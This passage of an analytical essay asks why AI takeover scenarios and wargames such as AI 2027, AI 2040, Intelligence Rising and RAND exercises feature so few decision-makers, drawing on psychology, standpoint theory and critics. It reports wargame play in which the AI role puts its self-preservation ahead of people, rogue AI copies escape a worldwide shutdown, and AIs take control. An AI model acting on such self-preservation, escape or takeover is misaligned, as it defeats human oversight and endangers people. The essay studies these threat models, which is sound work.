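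A motive, like a cause, can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman gave 171 students a sketch of a businessman under police investigation and had them rank possible findings by likelihood. For half the students, one finding was that he had killed an employee. For the other half, it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, which is a narrower claim and so can't be more probable. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than the finding that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second.

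Characters make a story easier to believe because they have motives. "The chief executive, afraid of losing the lead, persuaded the committee to keep using the system" is easier to believe than "The company kept using the system", though the added details make it less probable. The same applies to long chains of events. A story with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, has only about an 11% chance of happening exactly as told.

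Tversky and Kahneman also noticed that people find it easy to imagine a result that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding. People find it harder to imagine an equally probable result that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan going wrong somewhere. A disaster in which nobody decides anything can also happen in many unlikely ways, so writers may neglect it even if it is just as likely.

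These experiments measure how people judge stories, so they don't show that AI scenario writers fooled themselves. Some of those writers know the research well. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky retold the diplomatic experiment and told readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds. He and Nate Soares later partly followed that advice by telling readers that the details of their takeover story are invented.

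The second line of research is about leaders. Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich, in *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), named the habit of treating leaders as the main cause of whatever happens to their organisations. They studied the press, academic journals and students' interest in leadership, and ran three experiments on how people explain a company's results. Bligh and Schyns, in *The Romance Lives On*, report that when those results were extremely good or extremely bad, observers held the leader more responsible than subordinates or outside events, even though all three were equally likely causes. The bias was stronger for more extreme results.

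Bligh and Schyns also describe an experiment by Gibson and Schroeder (2003), in which observers blamed senior managers more than junior staff for failures. Observers also gave groups less credit and less blame than individuals, although the two conditions differed only in the label. Human extinction is about as bad as a result can be, so if these findings carry over from companies to history, readers will be unusually ready to believe that one chief executive was responsible for it, and slow to blame an industry.

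The evidence that people romanticise leadership is modest. In a 1987 follow-up, Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 business students facts about a company and one of four explanations for its results: its leadership, its employees, its market or changes in regulation. Students who read that the leaders were responsible rated the company as more profitable and less risky. *The Romance of Leadership*, a 2021 paper by Hammond, Schyns and colleagues, repeated the experiment in four studies and did not find the effect. The experiment tested whether crediting leaders makes people think better of a company. The failed replications therefore don't overturn the 1985 finding that people credit leaders too much, but they do make the wider theory less secure.

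People may also pay more attention to chief executives because chief executives have come to matter more. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) treat it as well documented that Americans attached much more importance to chief executives in the 2000s than in the 1950s, but they question whether a romantic illusion explains the change. They found that who the chief executive was accounted for a growing share of the differences in companies' performance.

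### Scenario scrutiny

Scenario writers can accept all of this and still defend the method, because writing a story exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in a vague plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) gives the fullest version of this defence. "Scenario scrutiny" means trying to write a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether everybody in the story is following their incentives. If no such story works, something is wrong with the proposal.

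Some proposals fail as soon as someone asks for details. Many people want democratic, multinational development of AI but may not be able to say which country would do what. Others want America to beat China to human-level AI. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the winner would do in the year before China caught up: hack Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, or just enjoy the economic growth?

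The group also caught one of its own mistakes this way. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could outprogram the best humans. The writers realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and changed their own policy priorities as a result. Writing an abstract essay on cooperation probably wouldn't have led them to make that correction.

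Asking about incentives also limits how much personality can matter. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that this doesn't work for leaders like Trump, who may act on ego or whim. The reply was that it counts against a plan, though not necessarily fatally, if the plan works only when a major actor behaves very differently from what its incentives suggest. In Tufekci's terms, this is a rule for writing sociological stories.

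Another commenter pointed out a weakness in this method, however, writing that scenarios "instantiate authority", meaning that every concrete story has to settle who may decide and who can overrule them, usually without arguing for it. The group's own example shows this weakness. It imagines a law that makes companies pay for the harm their AI causes, then places it in October 2027, when Agent-4 is under suspicion and DeepCent is two months behind. The law does nothing to help, and the group concludes that it misses the important part of the problem.

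But a liability law would work mainly in the years before a crisis, by changing what companies found worth building. A test set in the committee room favours policies that the people in the room can use. The group partly concedes this, acknowledging that liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier, that a critic might find a different scenario more plausible, and that the method suits grand plans better than small improvements.

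It also admits that writing a detailed scenario can make its writers more confident without making them less confused, and can lead them to overestimate the scenario's chances because they have imagined it so fully. Stories also can't easily express uncertainty, since nobody wants to read that the government nationalises AI with 38% probability. The group's remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points. That should help with overconfidence, but it will broaden the cast only if some of the new scenarios put other people in charge.

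### Works without a plot

If storytelling alone explained the small cast in AI scenarios, works on AI races that have no plot, such as formal models and policy memos, should feature more decision-makers, or none.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known formal model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the less careful the winner was, the greater the chance of disaster. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, and so can letting teams know more about one another's progress. Much like *AI 2027*, the model has a few developers, but it has no scenes, individuals or branch point, and any team with the same abilities and information would make the same choice. This is only partial evidence, because a game-theory model needs a short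 list of players almost as much as a story needs characters.

Arguments in ordinary prose are a better check on this explanation, and they also tend to focus on a few decision-makers. The AI Futures Project's warning about a tiny group in sole command of superintelligence doesn't depend on a story. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is mainly an argument about trends, and its decision-makers are much the same as those in *AI 2027*.

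Writers who start from a list of uncertainties can deliberately vary the number of decision-makers. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) produced the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios by consulting experts and using morphological analysis, which means listing the main things that could vary and combining their possible values. *Advanced AI Futures* (Wolf, 2025) explains that one of the two main variables is how widely power over AI development is spread. The Centre compares its work with the oil company Shell's energy scenarios and the pathways that climate scientists use, both of which combine a narrative with a quantitative model. The narratives in those scenarios and pathways depend on things like supply bottlenecks, inequality and the capacity of governments.

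Small groups of firms and governments also appear in works with no plot, so storytelling can't be the only reason for them. Storytelling is a much better explanation for two features of *AI 2027* that those works lack, a chief executive who only pretends to be neutral and a 6–4 vote.

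## The case that wargames and intended readers choose the cast

The organiser of a wargame has to assign the roles before play starts, and the number of players limits how many roles there are. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*, so part of its cast may have come from the roles in those games. The intended readers may have shaped the cast too, because a writer who wants to advise presidents has a reason to show presidents making decisions.

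### How an AI Futures exercise works

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run more than 30 times. Play begins in April 2027 of the group's scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The group starts there because it considers this the last point in its story that is close to a robust prediction. It thinks major government intervention is unlikely before then, and that governments will consider extreme moves afterwards. The late start leaves little time for slower measures, such as organising a union at an AI company or winning an election on the issue.

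Most games end with superintelligence. Sometimes the governments do little and leave the leading company in charge. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war.

Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one such afternoon. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI and sat across from people playing the US President and his chief of staff. A man to Adler's left played the entire AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

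Dice set the AI's values at the start, because nobody yet knows how to make an AI system behave as its makers want. Adler's roll went badly for humanity. The AI wasn't evil, but Adler had to put its self-preservation ahead of doing right by people whenever the two conflicted. Adler also admits that a human player's plans are probably worse than a real superintelligence's.

According to Adler, each player had a character with influence over AI and its effects. The organisers therefore can't use the exercise to discover who has influence, because they have already decided. The half-hour rounds reinforce their decision, since a real president might ignore AI for months but somebody playing the president has to act every round. After 25 such afternoons, the organisers will have watched presidents and company heads make many choices, and trade unions very few unless somebody happened to play one.

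Having one player represent a whole group also changes how the group behaves. The real AI safety community includes researchers, campaigners and company employees who disagree about many things. When one man plays all of them, they have a single opinion and can make a deal with the player acting as President.

Some versions include a role for the public. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, has roles for the US government, a leading AI company's management and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. These roles almost exactly match the cast of *AI 2027*. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays everyone else and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Because the US government is a single role, Congress can refuse the President only if that player or the facilitator decides that it does.

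Organisers also change the characters from game to game, which gives a rough test of how much the roles matter. One participant described two variants. In one, which resembled *AI 2040*, the American leadership was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the humans won easily by agreeing to pause. In the other, China's leaders had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power than America and nothing to offer a rival that was ahead and didn't want to stop. It couldn't persuade economic partners like Brazil to support its proposal either.

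The two games suggest that skill and good intentions matter less in such games than the computing power each player starts with, though two games are weak evidence and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. Another person involved in the China game estimated that five groups of AIs had about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. OpenAI's systems began as about a fifth of the world's AIs.

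According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI had about 11% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its share may well grow, so a fifth is a reasonable guess for a game set in the near future. But it is still the organisers' guess, and players without computing power can do little about it.

### The evidence from *Intelligence Rising*

A better documented game, *Intelligence Rising*, grew out of a role-play exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) review 43 games, played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams representing two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Tencent.

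In each two-year turn, a team chooses which AI technologies to research and can take any two policy actions its members think of. It can keep its moves secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using each team's budget and its scores for military, cyber and "soft" power.

The facilitators report that no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety concerns, although almost every game explicitly offered that choice. Many players already knew about AI risk. This supports the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which worried people carry on anyway.

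Other results fit *AI 2027* less well. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so those games had no single leader like OpenBrain. Players also tended to resist the idea that one company could grow rich enough to control the future. The facilitators suspect this resistance may be a failure of imagination, and point to the power of the East India Company in the 1700s.

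Gruetzemacher and colleagues also have the best evidence that a small cast is more than a convenience. When the game was new and unstructured, its designers tried adding other teams. Those that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it had very few possible actions and usually didn't affect the outcome much. The designers think this is why a game with so few players can produce fairly plausible stories about a complicated problem.

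But this evidence is thin. The paper mentions the experiment in a footnote that doesn't say which teams the designers tried or how often. In an unstructured game the facilitator decides what each action achieves, so a strike by data-centre builders matters only if the facilitator thinks it would.

The three facilitators had designed the game, and they acknowledge pushing its stories in particular directions. They found players largely by word of mouth, among people already interested in AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone working in, or training for, AI development or governance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a wargame with many more actors would be worth running, though they suspect the extra players might make little difference.

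The fixed list of companies has already caused one large omission, because OpenAI, which released ChatGPT, was in the game only through its investor Microsoft. The designers gave teams to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. They chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. By 2024, as the paper concedes, start-ups were developing the most innovative AI, and the designers had found Sam Altman's growing role at OpenAI hard to model.

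### Voters, Congress and courts as rolls of the dice

American voters do appear in *Intelligence Rising*, through a presidential election every second turn. The facilitator settles it by rolling a die, taking account of factors such as unemployment, the economy and foreign interference. Players on the American team sometimes spend a whole turn trying to win re-election. When the presidency passes from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president usually abandons earlier agreements, and those games tend to end badly.

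Congress and the courts work in a similar way. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may make the team pass an extra test that stands for opposition in Congress, or the team may have to beat the company in a contest of soft power that stands for a lawsuit.

So voters, legislators and judges affect the outcome, sometimes decisively, but nobody plays them. Someone turning such a game into a story would remember the new president tearing up a treaty, because a player chose to do it and argued about it at the table. The election would be a dice roll between chapters. *AI 2027* handles its own election in much the same way.

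*No Man's Land*, a game from the investment firm Lux Capital, puts voters even further into the background. In its opening text, Americans elect a television comedian who has promised to replace every government employee with AI. Voters make this major decision before the game begins.

### RAND's exercises for officials

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, uses an even narrower cast in its "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at every intellectual task. In the standard version, 10 to 16 players spend two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the players recommend what the President should do.

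Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of a game that begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, officials in the game learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading around the world.

In two of the four runs, the players chose to discuss how the public would respond, at first to prevent panic and later to learn how people might try to defend themselves. RAND's analysts took this as a sign that the government needs better ways to track the public's mood. Across all four runs, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

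A deadline narrows the cast further. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game in which China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the normal government procedures that give most other people a say.

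RAND's reason for this design is that Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with in advance. If so, it makes sense to invite and train the people who would meet in a crisis, though this doesn't imply that nobody else matters.

RAND's European exercises show how much a wargame's cast of decision-makers depends on who is invited. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used the same two-turn method. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had funded the company that made it.

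Europe's leaders hold summits that achieve nothing in *AI 2027*, whereas in these exercises European ministers have to decide whether to act against their own national champion. The roles differ mainly because RAND had invited Europeans. In the second turn, however, the ministers lose some of this power when a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which leaves them without leverage over FlowGPT's maker.

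### Games that seat other people

Courts and trade unions have no players of their own in *Intelligence Rising*, the Montréal exercise or RAND's council meetings, though there is no technical obstacle to adding them. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a forum post, praises five exercises about what would happen if an authoritarian candidate won the American presidency. The journalist Barton Gellman organised them for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Labour leaders were among the 175 participants, who included Republicans, Democrats and independents. The roles included Congress, judges, state officials, the news media and civil society. Gellman wanted to test whether democratic institutions would hold, so he needed people to play those institutions.

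RAND has come closest to a wider cast for AI in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026). The report draws on interviews, published research and observations from five tabletop exercises to examine what businesses and civil society could do. Insurers, investors and large customers could insist on safety measures before signing contracts. Unions and employers could prepare for job losses, and community groups could help local areas cope with shocks.

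Nearly everything on this list, like the liability law that the AI Futures Project tried out in its scenario, has to happen before a crisis, so none of it would make a good branch point.

Wargames therefore affect the cast, but the small cast probably didn't originate in them, because Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which is based on trends, has much the same cast. The AI Futures Project's current exercise takes its opening from *AI 2027*, so it can't count as independent support for that scenario. Organisers start with a belief about who has power, and the games then supply many vivid examples of those people using it.

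### Who reads the scenarios

Some of the people who play these games work for the organisations in them. The AI Futures Project's past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another game, played by well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures. The players shut down a rogue AI worldwide but still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and copies had already escaped.

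The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President Vance, the best-known reader of *AI 2027*, in an interview whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

A critic on an online forum took this as evidence that the scenario had failed, since its most powerful reader had apparently learned to fear China more than unsafe AI. Another user replied that the two endings differ in whether an American committee slows down, so the scenario does teach a lesson about safety. Both have a point, since the committee's decision is about safety, but the strongest argument for carrying on is always that DeepCent is two months behind.

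Evidence about other politicians is weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting on AGI that included two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from RAND and other institutes. It shows that lawmakers are discussing the subject, but not that they have read the scenarios. Participants broadly agreed that the risks grow as AI systems gain abilities, rather than depending on one technological milestone, a view that makes a single decisive vote less plausible.

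A wish to influence Washington is a weak explanation for the cast of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't present the scenario as advice for officials. They wrote that very few people had even tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence, and that they hoped to "spark a broad conversation". They offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Kokotajlo has also described the government in the story as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists, which would be an odd way to seek officials' support.

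This explanation fits *AI 2040* much better. In October 2025 the AI Futures Project announced that its next scenario would show roughly how it thought the US government should act during takeoff. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, the team moved the discussion of how to share out the galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because it feared putting off "fancy Washington policymakers".

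Alexander also hopes to reach the public. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, Alexander wants people to ask whether that politician has a vision as good as Plan A. But in this picture the public only judges plans that someone in office has to carry out. He also borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

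Advice assumes that the person receiving it can act on it. Cibralic and colleagues wrote for businesses and civil society, so they looked for things that insurers and unions could do. Writers who advise the US government must assume that it can do what they recommend. In a policy paper, the word "should" implies this, and readers can easily question it. A story instead shows a president making the decision and the decision working, so readers may come away more confident in presidents than the writers are.

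### The dispute over *AI 2040*

One of the most detailed criticisms of this approach came from a consultant the AI Futures Project had paid to find faults in *AI 2040*. The group asked the consultant to publish any remaining objections when the scenario came out in July 2026, and didn't review them before publication.

The consultant calls *AI 2040* an "optimistic forecast", something between a prediction and a recommendation. With this form, readers can't tell which events the writers want and which they dislike but consider realistic. In the story, people begin to trust AIs in 2039 and hand over control of the world to them in 2040. The consultant would prefer a far slower handover, because most people couldn't understand or consent to it so quickly. The writers may prefer that too and think nothing slower is politically possible, but readers can't tell from the story.

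How optimistic to be is also a political choice. The writers' slowdown still fits five centuries of progress into five years, and the consultant doubts anybody wants that. If even safety campaigners appear to recommend this pace, slower paths may start to look unrealistic.

The consultant's objection about domestic politics is the most relevant to the cast. *AI 2040* centres on ending a race between the United States and China. The consultant expects AI to cause enough trouble inside both countries, long before superintelligence, to make their leaders cautious for their own reasons. American Republicans fear a repeat of social media censorship, and Democrats fear entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. China's leaders worry about keeping control of their population. Even at the height of the Cold War, domestic conflicts such as civil rights mattered more to Americans than racing the Soviet Union.

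On this view, the two governments are the main characters only because the writers assumed a race. If the writers had started from domestic conflict, they would have needed parties, protest movements and voters. The consultant also fears that the assumption could come true. If the people most worried about AI keep describing a race as natural, trusting the other side begins to look naive. A treaty would last longer if it rested on existing domestic regulation, and one imposed from the top could help a leader gather power at home.

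This is also a forecast, and much of it is untested. Domestic anger about AI could push leaders towards blaming a foreign rival, and Vance's answer to Douthat shows how readily an American politician brings up China. But the objection identifies a choice the writers made before writing any scenes.

Kokotajlo replied that he was sympathetic to the criticisms but rejected the charge that his group uncritically accepts the idea of a sudden takeoff. In an essay giving only his own views, Alexander explains why the plan doesn't go more slowly. He argues that agreements between rivals tend to collapse. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was in trouble by 2023 and expired in 2026. China might also use the 1.5% of chips that inspectors couldn't find to build a dangerous military AI in a little over a decade. The plan therefore has to achieve its aims within a decade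 or two.

These are serious reasons, though both are about rivalry between the two governments. Alexander also partly confirms the complaint about mixing forecast and recommendation. He says superintelligence follows soon after the 2040 handover only for "narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs advise it.

Dave Friedman criticises the plan's politics more directly, arguing that a story can't test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy needs. Two rivals who fear a common danger must still agree on how to divide the gains. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse the deal. But Beijing would see a deal that kept America far ahead as containment. Inspectors can detect cheating, but they can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders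 or its relative power have changed.

The writers don't expect their plan to happen. Friedman reports that they individually give it a 3–15% chance, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the 48% figure assumes that a deal has been made, the chance of reaching one that lasts ten years without serious impairment is about 2–8%.

A plan that probably won't be adopted can still be the best one available, and Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. But Friedman's objection is still right about what the story can test. *AI 2040* exempts the American government from the group's usual question about incentives, so it can test whether China might accept a deal, but not whether a president would offer one or could deliver it.

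Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. He would also treat Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as parties with their own demands, whereas the plan predicts that worldwide participation will be "surprisingly easy". A scenario like this would need several legislatures and a dozen governments making decisions, far too many for a four-hour exercise with 14 players.

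## The case that authors write from where they have worked

Writers can assign decisions only to people and institutions they think of, and their jobs affect which ones come to mind. Several of the best-known scenario writers have worked at OpenAI or in the small network of organisations that study AI risk. They would find a company committee easy to imagine, but might find a courtroom or a union meeting much harder.

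### Where the writers have worked

Daniel Kokotajlo left a philosophy PhD to work at two research groups, AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and then joined OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. He did scenario planning there and, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), wrote detailed internal reports on how the race to human-level AI might unfold. This was well before he wrote *AI 2027* for the public. He resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as human-level AI approached.

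Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. The company dismissed him in April 2024. He has said he had earlier sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, and one of its main demands is that American laboratories protect their secrets from China.

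The other *AI 2027* writers came from elsewhere. Thomas Larsen did safety research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, and founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting project. Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard and had held a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger. The team also included Jonas Vollmer, an investor whose firm had invested early in Anthropic, according to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*.

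Of the five named writers, only Kokotajlo lists a frontier AI company among his past employers. So if the writers' jobs shaped their choice of decision-makers, the relevant workplaces extend beyond OpenAI to the think tanks, advocacy groups and forecasting projects whose staff read and comment on one another's work.

### Standpoint theory

The sociologist Karl Mannheim argued in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929) that people's political ideas depend on their place in society, so each group sees only part of the truth. He hoped that intellectuals, who come from many classes, could put the partial views together.

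The feminist philosophers who developed standpoint theory from the 1970s onwards were less hopeful about intellectuals. Sandra Harding, one of the theory's leading defenders, argued that social position shapes which questions occur to people and which facts they notice, and that people with little power can often see things that powerful people miss. For example, a domestic worker has to understand her employer's household as well as her own, while the employer can get by without knowing anything about hers.

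Harding advised beginning research from the lives of the people an institution ignores, and examining the researchers as critically as the things they study. She called this "strong objectivity". She didn't think that being poor or excluded automatically makes anyone right. Critics have asked how anybody could tell which position gives the better view without already having a neutral one. One practical answer is to see whether research from the neglected position turns up facts that everyone else can check.

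On this theory, working in the industry gave AI scenario writers some useful knowledge. Somebody who knew the industry only from companies' published safety rules might well have built *AI 2027* around a model's release, not its internal use. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 came out of internal tests, which suggests that the writers were right to focus on internal use.

The theory also predicts what insiders will miss. A governance researcher who writes reports for executives spends a lot of time wondering what would persuade them. He might naturally think that the outcome depends on whether leaders accept a memo, which is roughly how *AI 2027* reaches its branch point. He would have much less reason to think about the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They won their 20 concessions from OpenAI, which anyone can check, in the same year that *AI 2027* appeared. But the link between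 Kokotajlo's job and his plot is a guess, because nobody has tested it.

Kokotajlo also wasn't one of the people in charge. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins used the phrase "outsider within" for Black women who worked in white households and institutions, close enough to observe them but never full members. A dissenting employee at a technology company is in a far more comfortable position, but he too has to study his bosses without sharing their power. This may be why the executives in *AI 2027* are both so important and so unattractive. If Kokotajlo had merely overrated the importance of the people he worked with, he would probably have portrayed them more favourably.

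Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. The Centre for Future Generations describes it as a single timeline that follows computing power, algorithmic breakthroughs and the incentives of institutions. It has no committee making the key decisions, as one would expect if working at OpenAI changed his idea of who matters. But the story stops in 2026, before any takeoff, and individuals make few important decisions in the 2026 chapters of *AI 2027* either. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel covering 2027 and later, but he didn't publish one until he had left the company.

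Yudkowsky and Soares have spent their careers on AI risk outside the frontier companies, and their takeover story has no deciding committee. This also fits the theory, but only loosely, because Larsen came from the same institute and co-wrote a story that has one.

### The critics' case

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, traces the whole subject to a particular set of institutions in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema. He begins with RAND in the 1950s, where strategists planned for nuclear war and, in his view, taught people to think of intelligence as pure calculation, separate from culture and politics. The mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good then speculated about machines that improve their own design. From the 1990s Yudkowsky's circle built an elaborate theory of such machines, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*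 made it respectable in 2014.

O'Sullivan thinks the other causes were money and jobs. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, paid for research on AI risk and encouraged its members to work in governments and AI companies. One of his examples is Jason Matheny, a former head of an American intelligence research agency, who has described how effective altruists can gain influence through government posts. Matheny later became president of RAND.

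According to O'Sullivan, this history affects who gets to decide. Company leaders who warn of extinction while building the technology can present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians". If disaster is close, public debate seems dispensable. People who accept that superintelligence is inevitable may not notice that they have also accepted that a few technologists will choose the future.

O'Sullivan's alternative cast, unlike that of *AI 2027*, includes warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs and moderators who view violent material so that AI systems can learn to filter it. Some of these people already make decisions about AI. Unions have negotiated contract clauses on management by algorithm, and Indigenous organisations in Canada and New Zealand have set rules for the use of their communities' data. He would also give citizens' assemblies real authority over whether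 a city uses facial recognition. O'Sullivan's approach is close to what Harding recommended, because it starts from the people the usual story ignores.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, make a more careful version of the argument. They use the term "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff defines as a shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable future that science and technology could bring about. They compared three short manifestos. One came from MIRI, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI does now.

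Each manifesto has its own main characters. In MIRI's, governments and laboratories may gain power for a while, but the AI systems end up with it, much as in *AI 2027*. Andreessen's heroes are entrepreneurs and engineers, and regulators obstruct them. DAIR wants marginalised communities to help design technology and to be able to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups narrow the choices governments consider, because people worried about extinction favour central control, Andreessen's side rejects regulation, and some critics of the industry think reform is futile.

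This supports the idea that a group's outlook and the actors it focuses on go together, but it doesn't show that jobs produce either. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one prominent text for each group, and manifestos tend to state a position at its most extreme. They say professional background overlaps with their three categories but leave it to later research. They didn't analyse *AI 2027*.

They do cite a broader study by Bakiner, who read 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI law and found that different kinds of organisation described the problems of AI in distinct and often conflicting ways. This is better evidence that position matters, although organisations lobbying over a law have reasons to stress their own interests that forecasters don't.

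### What the origin of an idea can show

One reply to O'Sullivan is that showing where an argument came from doesn't refute it. Whether AI will speed up its own development doesn't depend on what RAND's strategists believed about intelligence. He concedes part of this, writing that the early theorists clarified questions about control that later proved useful. The attack on Hugging Face has also made it harder to treat uncontrolled AI as a purely imaginary problem.

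His claim that the story serves the people who tell it fits a chief executive who raises billions while warning of catastrophe, but not Kokotajlo, who resigned, or Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the companies to stop.

O'Sullivan also agrees with the scenario writers about who holds power now. He describes a small corporate elite that makes the decisions, and he thinks Microsoft's money determined the outcome when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. He disagrees with them mainly about whether stories like theirs help keep that elite in power.

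A writer's background is a better guide to what a scenario leaves out than to whether its arguments are sound. Readers can check a stated argument, but they are unlikely to notice an institution that never appears. This matters most in the 2027 chapters of *AI 2027*, where the writers had to rely more on their own sense of which people and institutions matter.

Their best defence is that they consulted other people. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that dozens of those who commented on the scenario were experts in AI governance or technical research. The people the AI Futures Project thanks include Ryan Greenblatt, who does safety research at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI. They also include Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Matt Chessen, who co-wrote one of RAND's wargame reports, and academics such as the computer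 scientist Yoshua Bengio.

These people disagree strongly about how dangerous AI is, so their comments probably removed many errors and weak arguments. But many of them work in the same few kinds of organisation. They would probably spot a wrong figure for chip production, but would be less likely to ask what a trade union would do.

### Scenarios from outside the companies

If the writers' jobs explain why their scenarios have so few decision-makers, scenarios written outside the AI companies should have more. Two sets allow a rough test: *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, and *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) produced for officials.

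The Brussels team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then cut them to nine. These include whether one developer is at least a year ahead and whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. The team treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and later revised the stories with expert advice.

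A list of factors can leave people out just as a wargame's list of roles can. One of the original 25 factors was a public backlash so strong that over seven in ten people in the United States, Europe and China would like AI development to stop. In the final nine, the team kept rivalry between the United States and China but left out the backlash because it saw a backlash as a cause of other factors on the list, such as a treaty.

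The published version has five stories, each with two endings.

| Story | What separates the endings | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Whether one enormous training run works | Investors, European governments, open-source developers, hackers |
| Big AI | How far an American ban on large open models reaches, and whether Europe has a strong model of its own | The US President, five American companies, the European Commission |
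| Diplomacy | Whether researchers can tell when an AI is being deceptive | Britain's AI Security Institute, governments at summits, a cautious AI company, millions of people who refuse to use AI |
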